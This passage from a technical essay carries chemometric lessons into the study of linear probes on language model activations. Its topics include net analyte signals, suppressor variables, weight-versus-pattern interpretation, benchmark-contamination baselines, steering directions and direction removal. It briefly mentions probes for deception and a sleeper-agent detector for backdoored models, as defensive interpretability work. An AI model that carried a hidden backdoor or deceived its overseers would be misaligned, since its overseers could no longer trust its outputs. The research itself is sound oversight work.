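Nine years later, Arnold, Liu and Olesberg (2007), in *Selectivity Assessment of Noninvasive Glucose Measurements*, obtained a similar result with a living rat. They recorded spectra through a thin fold of skin on the anaesthetised rat's back while raising and lowering its blood glucose over two hours. They then fitted one PLS model to the correct glucose values and another to incorrect ones. Both models seemed to predict glucose accurately.

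A false model of this kind can pass a permutation test. With the glucose-free samples, assigned values that followed a pattern in time gave a working model and random values did not, so the working model would have looked significant. The assigned values and the spectra really are related, because both change over the session, so this would not be a false positive in the usual sense. Shuffling destroys the pattern in time, so a permutation test cannot distinguish glucose from anything else that drifts in a similar way. Holding out whole stretches of time is a harder test, but a model that relies on a drift lasting the whole session could pass that too.

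When glucose is present, as it was in the rat, a model could predict incorrect glucose values partly from real glucose absorption if those values happen to rise and fall somewhat like the real ones. To find out what a model measures, a chemist needs information that does not come from the labels.

### The net analyte signal

For glucose, that information is the spectrum of the pure substance. Other substances absorb at the same wavelengths, so the useful part of this spectrum is the part that no combination of them can imitate. Chemists call it the net analyte signal. Let s be the pure spectrum at a concentration of 1, and let the columns of B be spectra that cover the background variation, such as changes in water, protein, fat and temperature. The net analyte signal is

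s\* = [I − B(B′B)⁻¹B′] s

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in square brackets removes whatever a weighted sum of the background spectra can reproduce, so s\* is orthogonal to all of them. The corresponding calibration weights are

b = s\* / ‖s\*‖²

If a sample contains glucose at concentration c and background components in amounts a, its spectrum is x = cs + Ba. The prediction x·b then equals c exactly for any background, because Ba is orthogonal to s\* and s·s\* equals ‖s\*‖².

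Suppose a chemist measures three wavelengths, and pure glucose has the spectrum s = (2, 1, 0). The only background variation is a baseline that raises all three readings equally, so B has the single column (1, 1, 1). Removing the baseline component from s leaves s\* = (1, 0, −1), and the weights are b = (1/2, 0, −1/2). A sample with a glucose concentration of 3 and a baseline of 5 has the spectrum (11, 8, 5), so the predicted concentration is (11 − 5)/2 = 3.

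Now suppose that the calibration samples contain no glucose, but the assigned concentrations happen to equal the baseline. PLS gives the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which reproduce every assigned value. These weights are orthogonal to the net analyte signal, so the model uses nothing specific to glucose. In an intermediate case, the samples do contain glucose, and it rises in step with the baseline. Every spectrum is then a multiple of (3, 2, 1), and PLS gives the weights (3, 2, 1)/14. The cosine between these weights and s\* is 0.38, and the model predicts 3.9 for the sample whose true concentration is 3.

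In the rat experiment, the weights fitted to the correct glucose values matched those of the net analyte signal, while the weights fitted to incorrect values did not resemble the signal's weights at all. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the rat spectra contain information specific to glucose, but that the earlier reports are questionable because false models are easy to produce.

The method depends on a good choice of B. If B leaves out a source of variation, s\* may still overlap with it. If B contains as many independent noisy spectra as there are wavelengths, nothing of s remains. Chemists therefore need to restrict B to the main patterns of background variation.

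### Fatty acids predicted from total fat

In biological samples, a correlate can be closely tied to the quantity of interest, whereas glucose and instrument drift are related only by accident. Eskildsen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of individual fatty acids in bovine milk by infrared spectroscopy*, studied 890 milk samples from Holstein and Jersey cows. Their models predicted individual fatty acids successfully, but relied on variation in total fat and differences between the breeds. As a check, the researchers added three fatty acids to skim milk. When several were present together, the spectra showed no signal specific to any one of them.

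A model of this kind can have a fairly high score. Suppose the amounts of two fatty acids are f + u₁ and f + u₂, where f follows total fat and accounts for 70% of the variance of each, and u₁ and u₂ are independent. A model that reads only f predicts both acids with an R² of 0.70. Its predictions for the two acids have a correlation of 1, although the real amounts have a correlation of 0.7. The predictions contain no information about the difference between the acids, u₁ − u₂.

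An R² of 0.70 is realistic for such data. *Quantification of bovine milk protein composition and coagulation properties using infrared spectroscopy* (Eskildsen, Skov and colleagues, 2016) reports values between 0.66 and 0.71 for three protein fractions and the curd firming rate in 832 samples. These predictions depended on total protein.

Both studies also calibrated models on one breed and tested them on the other. The predictions for fatty acids were biased and those for the protein β-casein were wrong, because the breeds differ in how these substances relate to total fat and total protein. Season may have contributed, since the Holstein samples date from October to December 2009 and the Jersey samples from February to April 2010. But a model that measured the substance itself should also have stayed accurate when the season changed.

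Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues (2021), in *Cage of covariance in calibration modeling*, describe a check that needs neither a pure spectrum nor a second breed. They compare the correlations among the predictions with those among the reference values. In milk, salmon and pork, the predicted fatty acid values were more strongly correlated with one another than the reference values were. For total fat, protein and lactose in milk, the correlations stayed about the same, as they should if the model predicts each from its own signal. However, the test on fat, protein and lactose was too easy to pass, because the instrument had calculated their reference values from the same infrared spectra and the researchers had only added some noise.

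In one of their examples, infrared models that appear to predict two fatty acids well would mislead a breeder who wants cows whose milk contains more C14:0 relative to C6:0. Gas chromatography, the reference method, placed three of the samples among those with a high ratio. None of the three stood out in the infrared predictions, and one appeared to have a below-average ratio.

Researchers can use the same check when they train several probes on the same activations. Suppose each of the 100 invented statements has two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether it is widely repeated, and the labels agree on 70 statements. If a probe for each label always gives the same answer as the other, both can be right on those 70, and exactly one is right on each of the other 30. Both can therefore reach 85% accuracy while reading a single property, if each is right on 15 of the 30. Researchers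 should look at those 30 statements separately, especially the widely repeated falsehoods.

### Structured wrong labels

As with the wrong glucose values that follow a pattern in time, a researcher can give statements labels that don't track truth but keep their relation to a suspected correlate. Suppose every topic in the invented example uses the same ten sentence templates in the same order, and a statement's template predicts its label 85% of the time. The researcher can then give each statement the label of the statement in the same position in the next topic. The new labels keep their relation to the templates but no longer depend on whether the statement itself is true.

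The new labels agree with the real ones on about 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the statements, so a probe that reads only truth could score about 75% on the new labels. A probe that reads only the template would score 85%. A score clearly above 75% is evidence that the probe can use the template. An ordinary shuffle would not reveal this, because it breaks the link between label and template.

The researcher can also train a probe where truth cannot be present. *Diagnosing indirect relationships in multivariate calibration models* did something similar with spectra.

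That 2021 paper used 20 water samples in which the amounts of fructose and riboflavin varied together. Fructose does not absorb visible light, so a model that predicts fructose from the visible wavelengths must rely entirely on riboflavin. Similarly, in a left-to-right language model, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. If the last word decides whether a statement is true, a probe on the token before it can do better than chance only by using correlates.

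### Text-only baselines and benchmark contamination

Shifting the labels tests one suspected correlate at a time, whereas a text-only baseline covers many at once. The researcher trains a classifier on features such as length, punctuation and word counts, using the same folds as for the probe. If this classifier scores as high as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network represents truth.

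The baseline should include only features irrelevant to the claim. A network computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe, even one that reads truth.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used such a baseline to study benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. One test for contamination trains a probe to separate texts the model may have seen from texts it cannot have seen. The WikiMIA data set supplies both groups, using Wikipedia texts from before and after the training cutoff. Braun's baseline reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.856 on this task. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported an AUROC of 0.698 for an activation probe on WikiMIA, better than competing methods. With equal accuracy on both groups, a balanced accuracy of 0.856 implies an AUROC of at least 0.73, so the text alone separates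 the groups better than that probe did.

The baseline's inputs include averages of the model's token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer processes them. Braun's description of the baseline as a classifier that never queries the model is therefore not quite accurate, but these averages depend only on which tokens a text contains. The same kind of baseline scored between 0.490 and 0.521 on training and validation texts from the Pile, a large text collection that its makers had split more evenly.

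It is unsafe to subtract the baseline's accuracy from the probe's and treat the remainder as genuine, because a classifier with more features estimates its weights less precisely from the same number of examples. In Braun's simulations, the baseline scored 65.2% with 96 features but only 57.0% with 1,200, so the probe's apparent advantage grew although there was no contamination to detect. At a nominal 5% level, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 99%.

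Braun's alternative uses structured wrong labels. It takes texts that are all supposed to be new to the model and divides them by a surface feature, so that the two groups differ about as much as the real ones. It then trains a probe at each layer to separate these placebo groups. If neither group was in the training data, any pattern across the layers must come from differences in the text. For WikiMIA, placebo accuracy varied across layers by 12.6 points in one model and 29.1 in another, with a peak in the middle of the network. A peak in the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that a probe reads anything deeper than surface features.

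Braun's fairest tests used a model that Oren and colleagues had trained on data containing a random selection of questions from a benchmark. Random selection balances all correlates on average, including those nobody has thought of, and the text-only baseline scored only 0.508 to 0.515. Braun ran four tests, with questions that had been inserted either 7 or 50 times. Only one was significant (p = 0.0075), and it used the questions inserted 7 times, which should have given the weaker signal. When Braun allowed for how much the placebo correction varied between random splits, p rose to 0.0745. The tests therefore found no clear sign of contamination, although they could have missed a small effect.

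A correlate can also be a consequence of the property. A contaminated model answers more of the inserted questions correctly, so a probe that reads activations after the answer might detect the model's competence rather than its familiarity with the question. Braun avoids this by reading the activations before the answer appears.

### Recognising the data set

Examples from different sources can differ in ways that are hard to list in advance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) examined five networks pretrained on EEG, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For every network, a linear probe could tell which of two clinical data sets a recording came from, with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the average AUROCs were between 0.488 and 0.506. Balancing the sizes of the two data sets made no difference. For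 one network, REVE, the AUROC stayed above 0.999 after Zare restricted the frequencies and rescaled each short segment of the recordings.

The data sets differ in equipment, processing, population and diagnoses, so the result does not show which of these differences the probes use. It also does not undermine Zare's diagnostic scores, because each diagnostic probe was trained and tested within one data set. But if a researcher pooled patients from one hospital with healthy people from another, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting only which hospital each person's data came from.

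A truth probe has the same weakness if the researcher copies true statements from an encyclopedia and asks a language model to write the false ones, because the probe may separate them by source. Training a second probe to predict the source shows whether this shortcut is available. If each source supplies true and false statements in equal proportions, knowing the source does not help predict truth, even if the second probe identifies the source perfectly. Otherwise, the researcher can balance the sources or evaluate the truth probe within each source.

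Zare's diagnostic results include another probe that passes a permutation test without supporting the claim of interest. A probe on the network BIOT separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836, and none of 100 shuffles did as well (p = 1/101). But the same network with random weights reached 0.835, and so did a set of handcrafted EEG features. These features may be good signs of disease, so the probe isn't necessarily reading the wrong thing. The results give no good evidence that pretraining helped, but a modest benefit remains possible because only one random network was tested and the confidence intervals are wide.

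### Statement length in the invented example

Suppose the researcher made the true statements more precise than the false ones, and therefore longer. True statements average 14 tokens and false ones 11, with a standard deviation of 3 in each class. A classifier that labels statements longer than 12.5 tokens true and the rest false is right with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. The probe at layer 15 scores 90%, but the researcher doesn't yet know how much of that accuracy depends on length.

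Assume that the activations contain a truth signal and a length signal, which are independent and normally distributed within each class. Let the class means be T standard deviations apart on the truth signal and L apart on the length signal. The best linear probe weights the signals in proportion to T and L, which gives a total separation of

D = √(T² + L²)

and an accuracy of Φ(D/2). An accuracy of 90% requires D = 2.56. Since L = 1 here, T is √(2.56² − 1) = 2.36, and a probe that used only the truth signal would score Φ(1.18), or 88%. Length alone gives 69%, but it adds only two points to what the truth signal already provides.

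The same formulas show how the original probe would do on new statements. If true and false statements have the same average length, the separation drops to T²/D. If the false statements are now the longer ones by three tokens, it is (T² − L²)/D. The second row of the table starts from a probe with an accuracy of 72%:

| Accuracy on the original statements | Probe that uses only the truth signal | Original probe, equal lengths | Original probe, false statements longer |
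|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| 72% | 62% | 56% | 39% |

The weaker probe relies mostly on length, and it falls below chance when we reverse the relation between length and truth. Reversing a suspected correlate is therefore a more sensitive test than balancing it. Either test shows whether the existing probe relies on length. Training a new probe on balanced statements shows whether truth can be decoded without length.

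The researcher could balance the existing data by sorting the statements into narrow ranges of length and keeping equal numbers of true and false ones in each. Braun's protocol includes a step of this kind. Two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart overlap by 62%, so at most about 62 of the 100 statements would remain. With so few statements, an accuracy of 62% would be less than two standard errors above chance. Writing new statements is usually better, for instance by adding details to the false ones.

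### Matched pairs

Matched pairs control several correlates at once by changing only what makes a statement true or false. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" are true, while "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" are false. Every word occurs equally often in the true and false statements, so both classes also have the same average length. A classifier that adds up a score for each word gives the two true statements the same total as the two false ones. If it scores both true statements above its threshold, at least one false statement must also be above it, so it can get at most three of the four right.

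A probe could still respond to how expected the last word is, because "Paris" and "France" occur together more often in ordinary text than "Paris" and "Italy". Negated statements help separate this correlate from truth, because "Paris is not in Italy" is true even though it combines the less common pair. A probe that responds only to how well the names go together would get the negated statements wrong, which may explain why some truth probes failed on negation.

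For some properties, suitable pairs may be hard to construct. In a LessWrong discussion of sparse autoencoders, Marks gives the example of distinguishing a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks a human believes. Wherever people know the right answer, both models say the same thing. Marks hopes researchers can handle such cases by finding the unwanted concept inside the network and removing it. He and his colleagues used this approach to remove a known correlation with gender from a classifier, without data that isolated gender. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than expected.

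Another participant in that discussion recalls experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified well but mostly fitted spurious correlations. The difference of class means reportedly worked better, especially for changing the network's behaviour. The comment gives no figures, so it is weak evidence. The difference of class means also does not protect against a correlate in the training data. In the length example, it has the weights assumed in the table, so it relies on length just as much.

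### A substitute for the pure spectrum

Nobody can record the activations of pure truth, but matched pairs could provide an approximation. The researcher would take pairs on topics that the probe has not been trained on, subtract the false statement's activations from the true one's, and average the differences to get a vector d. For the background, the researcher would collect differences between statements that vary in length, wording or topic but have the same truth value. With the main patterns among these differences as the columns of B, the counterpart of the net analyte signal is

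d\* = [I − B(B′B)⁻¹B′] d

The researcher could then compare d\* with the weights of the trained probe. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be very unlikely by chance, even though the two directions would be almost orthogonal. A low cosine would not prove that the probe is wrong, because quite different weights can give similar predictions when activations are collinear. Comparing the scores that both directions assign to new statements would also help.

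The sleeper-agent detector that Barez and colleagues describe comes close to this idea, because its direction came from question-and-answer pairs unrelated to the trigger. It shows that an independently derived direction can work as a detector, but not that one can be used to check a trained probe. It is unclear whether anyone has tried checking a truth probe this way.

The substitute would also be less trustworthy than a pure spectrum, because a prober has to infer the truth direction from statements, while a chemist can dissolve a known amount of glucose in water and measure its spectrum. If the true statement in every pair is also the more familiar one, d reflects both familiarity and truth, and averaging over more pairs will not remove the effect of familiarity. The background differences can remove it only if some of them vary familiarity while keeping truth fixed, for example by comparing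 well-known facts with obscure ones.

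## Interpreting the weights when the variables are correlated

Suppose the probe at layer 15 has passed every test so far, including the one for statement length, and ten of its 4,096 weights are much larger than the rest. However accurate the probe is, this does not show that those ten neurons represent truth, because a neuron can have a large weight with no information about truth, or a weight near zero with plenty of it.

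### A large weight on an uninformative variable

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example with two sensors. The first records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, although x₂ contains nothing of s. Similarly, the glucose weights derived from the net analyte signal, (1/2, 0, −1/2), were zero at the second wavelength, where glucose absorbed, and nonzero at the third, where it did not.

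Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age by giving it a nonzero weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor gets twice the weight of the informative variable. The informative variable has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the suppressor has a correlation of 0.04, but the best weighted sum of the two reaches 0.92.

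When neurons are correlated, the weights alone don't show whether a probe relies on a correlate of truth, such as statement length. A large weight on a neuron that responds to length may mean that the probe uses length to predict truth. But it may also mean that the probe subtracts the effect of length from other neurons, which makes its output less dependent on length.

### From weights to a pattern

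Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights w into a pattern a, using the covariance matrix Σ of the variables:

a = Σw / (w′Σw)

Each entry of a is the covariance between one variable and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. Suppose s and d are independent, with variances 1 and 4. The rows of Σ are then (5, 4) and (4, 4). With w = (1, −1), Σw is (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), and w′Σw is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The weights combine the variables to recover s, and the pattern gives the amount of s in each variable.

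Some popular alternatives, such as permutation importance, have the same problem. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one variable and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Shuffling x₂ would ruin the prediction, because the disturbances would no longer cancel. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives this kind of result for a two-variable classifier, where permutation importance assigns the suppressor nonzero importance even though the suppressor's entry in the pattern is exactly zero.

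Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels and 1,000 samples each, in which the disturbance was six times as strong as the signal. The patterns of their logistic classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The weights correlated with it at only 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. All the classifiers put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid that contained only the disturbance. These weights were so stable across data sets that they would have passed a significance test.

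For least-squares regression, the researcher can compute the pattern without training a probe. The least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹ times the covariances between the variables and y, so multiplying the weights by Σ returns those covariances. With two classes, the covariances are proportional to the difference between the class means. The pattern of a least-squares probe therefore has the same direction as the mass-mean probe. The same is true for linear discriminant analysis, but only approximately true for penalised or logistic probes.

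When there are more activations than statements, infinitely many probes can fit the training labels exactly. Each of them has Xb = y, and hence X′Xb = X′y, so they all have the same pattern on the training statements even though their weights differ. That pattern depends only on the activations and the labels. To learn anything about a particular probe from its pattern, the researcher has to estimate Σ from other statements.

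The pattern also does not separate truth from its correlates. If true statements are longer than false ones, neurons that respond to length will appear in the pattern because their activations vary with the probe's score. A probe that has learned mostly noise has a pattern that is mostly noise, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking the probe's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a brain-imaging study that applies the transformation, interprets only the pattern's absolute values because class coding, penalties and correlated sources can affect the signs.

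### Chemometric measures of importance

Chemists have their own measures of how much a variable matters in a PLS model. The most common is variable importance in projection (VIP):

VIPⱼ = √(K · Σₐ SSₐwₐⱼ² / Σₐ SSₐ)

Here K is the number of variables, wₐⱼ is the weight of variable j in component a (with each component's weights scaled to length 1), and SSₐ = qₐ²tₐ′tₐ is the variation in y that the component accounts for. The squared VIP scores average 1, and many analysts keep variables that score above 1.

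The selectivity ratio starts from the model's predictions. The chemist computes t = Xb/‖b‖ and regresses every variable on it, which gives the loadings p = X′t/(t′t). The ratio for variable j is then

SRⱼ = variance of tpⱼ / variance of (xⱼ − tpⱼ)

so a variable scores high if the predictions account for most of its variation. Because p is proportional to X′Xb, it has the same direction as Haufe and colleagues' pattern. A related measure, significance multivariate correlation (sMC), replaces these loadings with the regression coefficients themselves.

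The jack-knife, which selected the wavelengths in the beer example, measures the uncertainty of each coefficient. With M groups of samples and bⱼ₍ₘ₎ as the coefficient when group m is left out,

s²(bⱼ) = (M − 1)/M · Σₘ (bⱼ − bⱼ₍ₘ₎)²

A coefficient is significant if bⱼ/s(bⱼ) is large enough in a t-test.

The two-sensor example, with a variance of 1 for the signal and 4 for the disturbance, shows how much the measures can disagree:

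| Measure | x₁ = s + d | x₂ = d |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| VIP | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| sMC | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Selectivity ratio | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

VIP ranks the suppressor, x₂, above x₁. The first PLS component consists of x₁ alone, because only x₁ covaries with s, but the strong disturbance in x₁ limits this component to 20% of the variation in s. The second component uses x₂ to cancel the disturbance and accounts for the other 80%. The VIP scores are therefore √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63 for x₁ and √(2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.26 for x₂, and a threshold of 1 would discard x₁, the only variable that contains the signal. The jack-knife does not identify the suppressor either, because every refit gives the weights 1 and −1, so both coefficients are significant.

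VIP seems to do better when there are more variables. *Variable Selection and Redundancy in Multivariate Regression Models* tested the measures on simulated data with 100 samples and 500 variables, of which 50 contained only predictive components, 100 contained both predictive and disturbing ones, 100 contained only disturbances and 250 were noise. VIP and the selectivity ratio selected almost none of the disturbances or the noise, probably because the 50 purely predictive variables left the model with little to cancel. None of the methods found all the relevant variables. The best, uninformative variable elimination, found about 80% at the lower noise level.

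Collinearity causes a different error in the jack-knife. If ten neurons are near-copies of one informative signal, the probe can shift weight among them whenever the training data change, so each coefficient looks uncertain even though all ten neurons carry the signal. The selectivity ratio gives all ten a high score, but it also gives a high score to any other variable that correlates with the predictions. It can underrate an informative variable that contains a strong disturbance, such as x₁, which scores only 0.25. *Review of Variable Selection Methods for Discriminant-Type Problems in Chemometrics* adds that VIP and the selectivity ratio can both overfit, because they use the parameters of a PLS-DA model that may be overfitted.

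### What a discarded variable may contain

Variables that a selection method discards may still carry the same information as those it keeps. *Variable Selection and Redundancy* compares three ways of choosing a small set from the 401 wavelengths of the diesel benchmark to predict the fuel's freezing temperature. Covariance selection, which repeatedly picks the wavelength with the largest squared covariance with y and subtracts its contribution, kept 15 wavelengths. A genetic algorithm kept 23, and the Kennard-Stone algorithm, applied to wavelengths instead of samples, kept 15. The sets overlapped only partly, and some absorption peaks appeared in just one of them, but the errors on the test set were 3.19, 3.19 and 3.22. Several peaks are overtones of the same bonds, so a model can replace one with another with little loss of accuracy.

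The same study, which uses 53 molecular descriptors to predict the biological activity of 31 compounds, contains a real variable that resembles a suppressor. Two descriptors dominate the second component of its best five-variable model, yet their correlations with activity are only 0.23 and 0.00. A filter that ranks descriptors one at a time would have missed both. However, with 31 compounds and no test set, the search may have found a combination that fits by chance.

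Redundancy matters most when the researcher wants a causal explanation. In an example from the study, the candidate variables for a model of liver cirrhosis are age, sex and alcohol consumption. Because men drink more on average, stepwise selection may keep sex and drop alcohol. A reader who sees only the final model would not learn that alcohol had been a candidate. The study's remedy is to plot the correlations of all variables, including the discarded ones, with the model's components.

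A prober can correlate each of the 4,096 neurons with the probe's score in the same way. A more direct check is to remove the ten selected neurons from the data and train a new probe on the other 4,086. If the new probe also reaches 90%, there is no reason to call the ten "the truth neurons".

### Intervals of wavelengths and groups of neurons

Chemists can avoid choosing among near-copies by selecting whole intervals of wavelengths. For the olive oils measured at 612 wavelengths, a chemist might form 18 intervals of 34, fit a PLS model to each and compare the cross-validated errors. The chemist then interprets each interval's error, so it doesn't matter which reading inside the interval has the largest weight. Brain researchers do something similar with "searchlights", which are small volumes of tissue. As Haufe and colleagues note, high accuracy in one searchlight shows that the volume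 contains information somewhere, whatever the weights are.

The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so an interval such as neurons 1,400 to 1,433 is an arbitrary group. Renumbering the neurons and adjusting their connections to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged. Researchers can instead compare probes across groups that the architecture defines, such as layers and attention heads.

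Within a layer, the researcher can group neurons whose activations are correlated. This requires no labels, so it causes no selection bias, but the groups depend on which texts the researcher uses. Two neurons' activations may be correlated across statements about capital cities but not across statements about animals. Wavelengths near 1,450 nm, in contrast, form a group because the O–H bond absorbs light in that range.

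### How often each variable returns

If collinearity makes a selection arbitrary, repeating it on slightly different data should produce a different set of variables. The counts from double cross-validation provide one such check, and *Variable Selection and Redundancy* suggests keeping a variable only if its count reaches a threshold such as 80%. To get more repetitions, a prober can draw 100 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the statements, use each to select ten neurons, and report how often each neuron was selected.

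Counts of how often each neuron is selected across subsamples need a baseline, because the subsamples overlap. Suppose 4,096 neurons contain only noise, and a researcher picks the ten that score best on 100 statements. In a subsample with 80% of the statements, a neuron's standardised difference between the classes is √0.8 times its original value plus a random part with standard deviation √0.2. This difference must exceed about 3.03 for the neuron to be in the top ten again, and the average probability of that for the original ten is about 43%. If a neuron must be selected in at least 80% of subsamples to pass, about one noise neuron will still pass for every two data sets analysed. Repeating the whole count on shuffled labels gives the right baseline. If the statements fall into topics, each subsample should leave out whole topics.

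Low counts can also mislead. If five near-copies carry the signal and the method keeps only one of them each time, it will select each about 20% of the time, so it helps to count correlated groups as well as single neurons. A high count doesn't prove that a neuron carries the signal either. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, the misplaced weights were highly stable because the disturbance they cancelled was present in every data set.

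### "The deception neurons" and sparse-autoencoder features

Suppose a researcher trains an L1-penalised probe to detect deception and finds that only 12 neurons have non-zero weights. These are not necessarily "the deception neurons", because an L1 penalty limits the number of neurons in the probe, not the number that carry the information. Haufe and colleagues make this point about penalties in general, noting that sparse weights can extract a signal present in many channels. Some of the 12 may be suppressors, and hundreds of discarded neurons may be near-copies of the other selected ones.

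Probes on sparse-autoencoder features have the same problem, even though each feature may have a readable label. Suppose the deception probe gives a large negative weight to a feature for legal language. Legal language may be rarer in the deceptive texts. Alternatively, another feature may respond to both deception and legal language, and the negative weight subtracts the legal-language part. Legal language may then be equally common in both classes. The covariance between each feature and the probe's score distinguishes these cases, so it belongs beside the weights. If the autoencoder has split one concept into several similar features, the L1 penalty may also keep a different one each time the data change.

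### "The truth direction" for detecting and for steering

A direction does not depend on singling out neurons, but the phrase "the truth direction" still assumes that there is only one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ_W is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, w_λ has the direction of Δμ. The probe corrects more strongly for correlated variation when λ is smaller. Values of λ are in units of τ, the average variance per activation.

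They tested each direction both as a probe and for steering, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. As a probe, the direction had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, or positive from negative reviews. For steering, they added the direction to the activations and measured how far the model's preferences moved towards true answers or positive words. Adding more of the direction has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

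The best probes had λ near τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. However, steering towards true answers with the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with Δμ. This fits the distinction between weights and patterns, since much of the best probe's direction cancels variation unrelated to truth.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. But the probing and steering texts differed, and when Sadeghi and Becker matched them, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction still lay closer to Δμ than the best probe did. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula instead of training a logistic probe, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary probes.

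Mehrafarin and Konstas likewise built steering directions from class means instead of their probes' weights. For each question, they took the mean of the activations that led to a correct answer and subtracted half the mean of those that did not. They then rotated the last activation vector of the direct prompt to point in this direction, which raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Building these directions required the correct answers, so the gain does not show what a model could do unaided. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was only 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. No single direction was enough to solve a task, even though their probes had often worked across tasks. However, the average was at a disadvantage because a full rotation also replaces whatever the vector contained about the particular question.

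### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

Steering shows that pushing a network's activations along a direction changes its output, but not that the network normally uses the information the probe reads. The usual test for that is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the output changes.

Collinearity undermines this test. For example, water absorbs near 1,450 nm and again around 1,900–1,950 nm. If a calibration model relies only on the first band, and a chemist replaces all readings in that band with their average, the model stops working. But a new model fitted to the second band predicts water as well as before, so the spectra still contain information about water.

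The later layers of a network are like another calibration model whose weights the researcher does not know. Removing the first band ruins the output if these layers use that band and leaves it unchanged if they use the second, but the information remains in both cases. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, makes the same argument with an activation vector h = (y, y) that holds a label twice. Removing the first copy makes a probe that uses it fail, but a new probe can recover the label from the second copy without loss.

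Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, already allows for such copies. It uses iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Amnesic probing then removes all these directions from the running network at once. Jiang criticizes the shortcut, taken by many later studies, of removing only the first direction.

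### The experiments in *Refit the Probe*

Jiang used three artificial tasks in which the correct label is known at every position:

- Parity: whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even.
- S₃: the current order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, with six possible orders.
- Dyck-2: the current nesting depth in a sequence with two types of brackets, from 0 to 10.

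The models were small four-layer networks with 128 activations per layer. They included a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), two versions of Mamba (which carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations four times and also fine-tuned three pretrained models, Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

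Removing one direction hardly ever removed the information. In 58 of the 60 runs, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original score. On Dyck-2, probes on the transformer's first layer were 100% accurate both before the removal and when refitted after it. The removal reduced the transformer's task accuracy on Dyck-2 by close to a third, while the losses on Parity and S₃ were between 0% and 4.9%. However, an appendix lists Parity losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which are inconsistent with this range.

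Jiang then removed up to 100 directions by iterative nullspace projection and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The table gives some of the results, with each loss shown as a share of the model's accuracy above chance. Chance accuracy is 50% for Parity, 17% for S₃ and 9% for Dyck-2.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Accuracy of a refitted probe | Loss | Loss with random directions |
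|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% | 46% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% | 97% | 0% |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 19% | 97% | 4% |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 31% | 93% | 59% |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 32 | – | 83% | 4% |

Representations that had seemed irrelevant when one direction was removed now seemed essential. In nine of the ten combinations for Parity and S₃, the network lost between 78% and 98%, compared with at most 4% for random directions. On Parity, the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 71% and 89%, compared with 2% and 1% for random directions.

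The results for Parity and S₃ are less surprising given that Jiang nearly always removed the directions at the last of the four layers. Presumably only a normalisation step and the output layer follow, and the output layer is itself a linear readout of the same label, so the network can hardly answer correctly once no linear readout works. In one Mamba run, however, the network still solved Parity after removing 23 directions had brought a new probe down to chance, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The small losses from removing one direction make sense if the output layer used a different weighting from the probe's.

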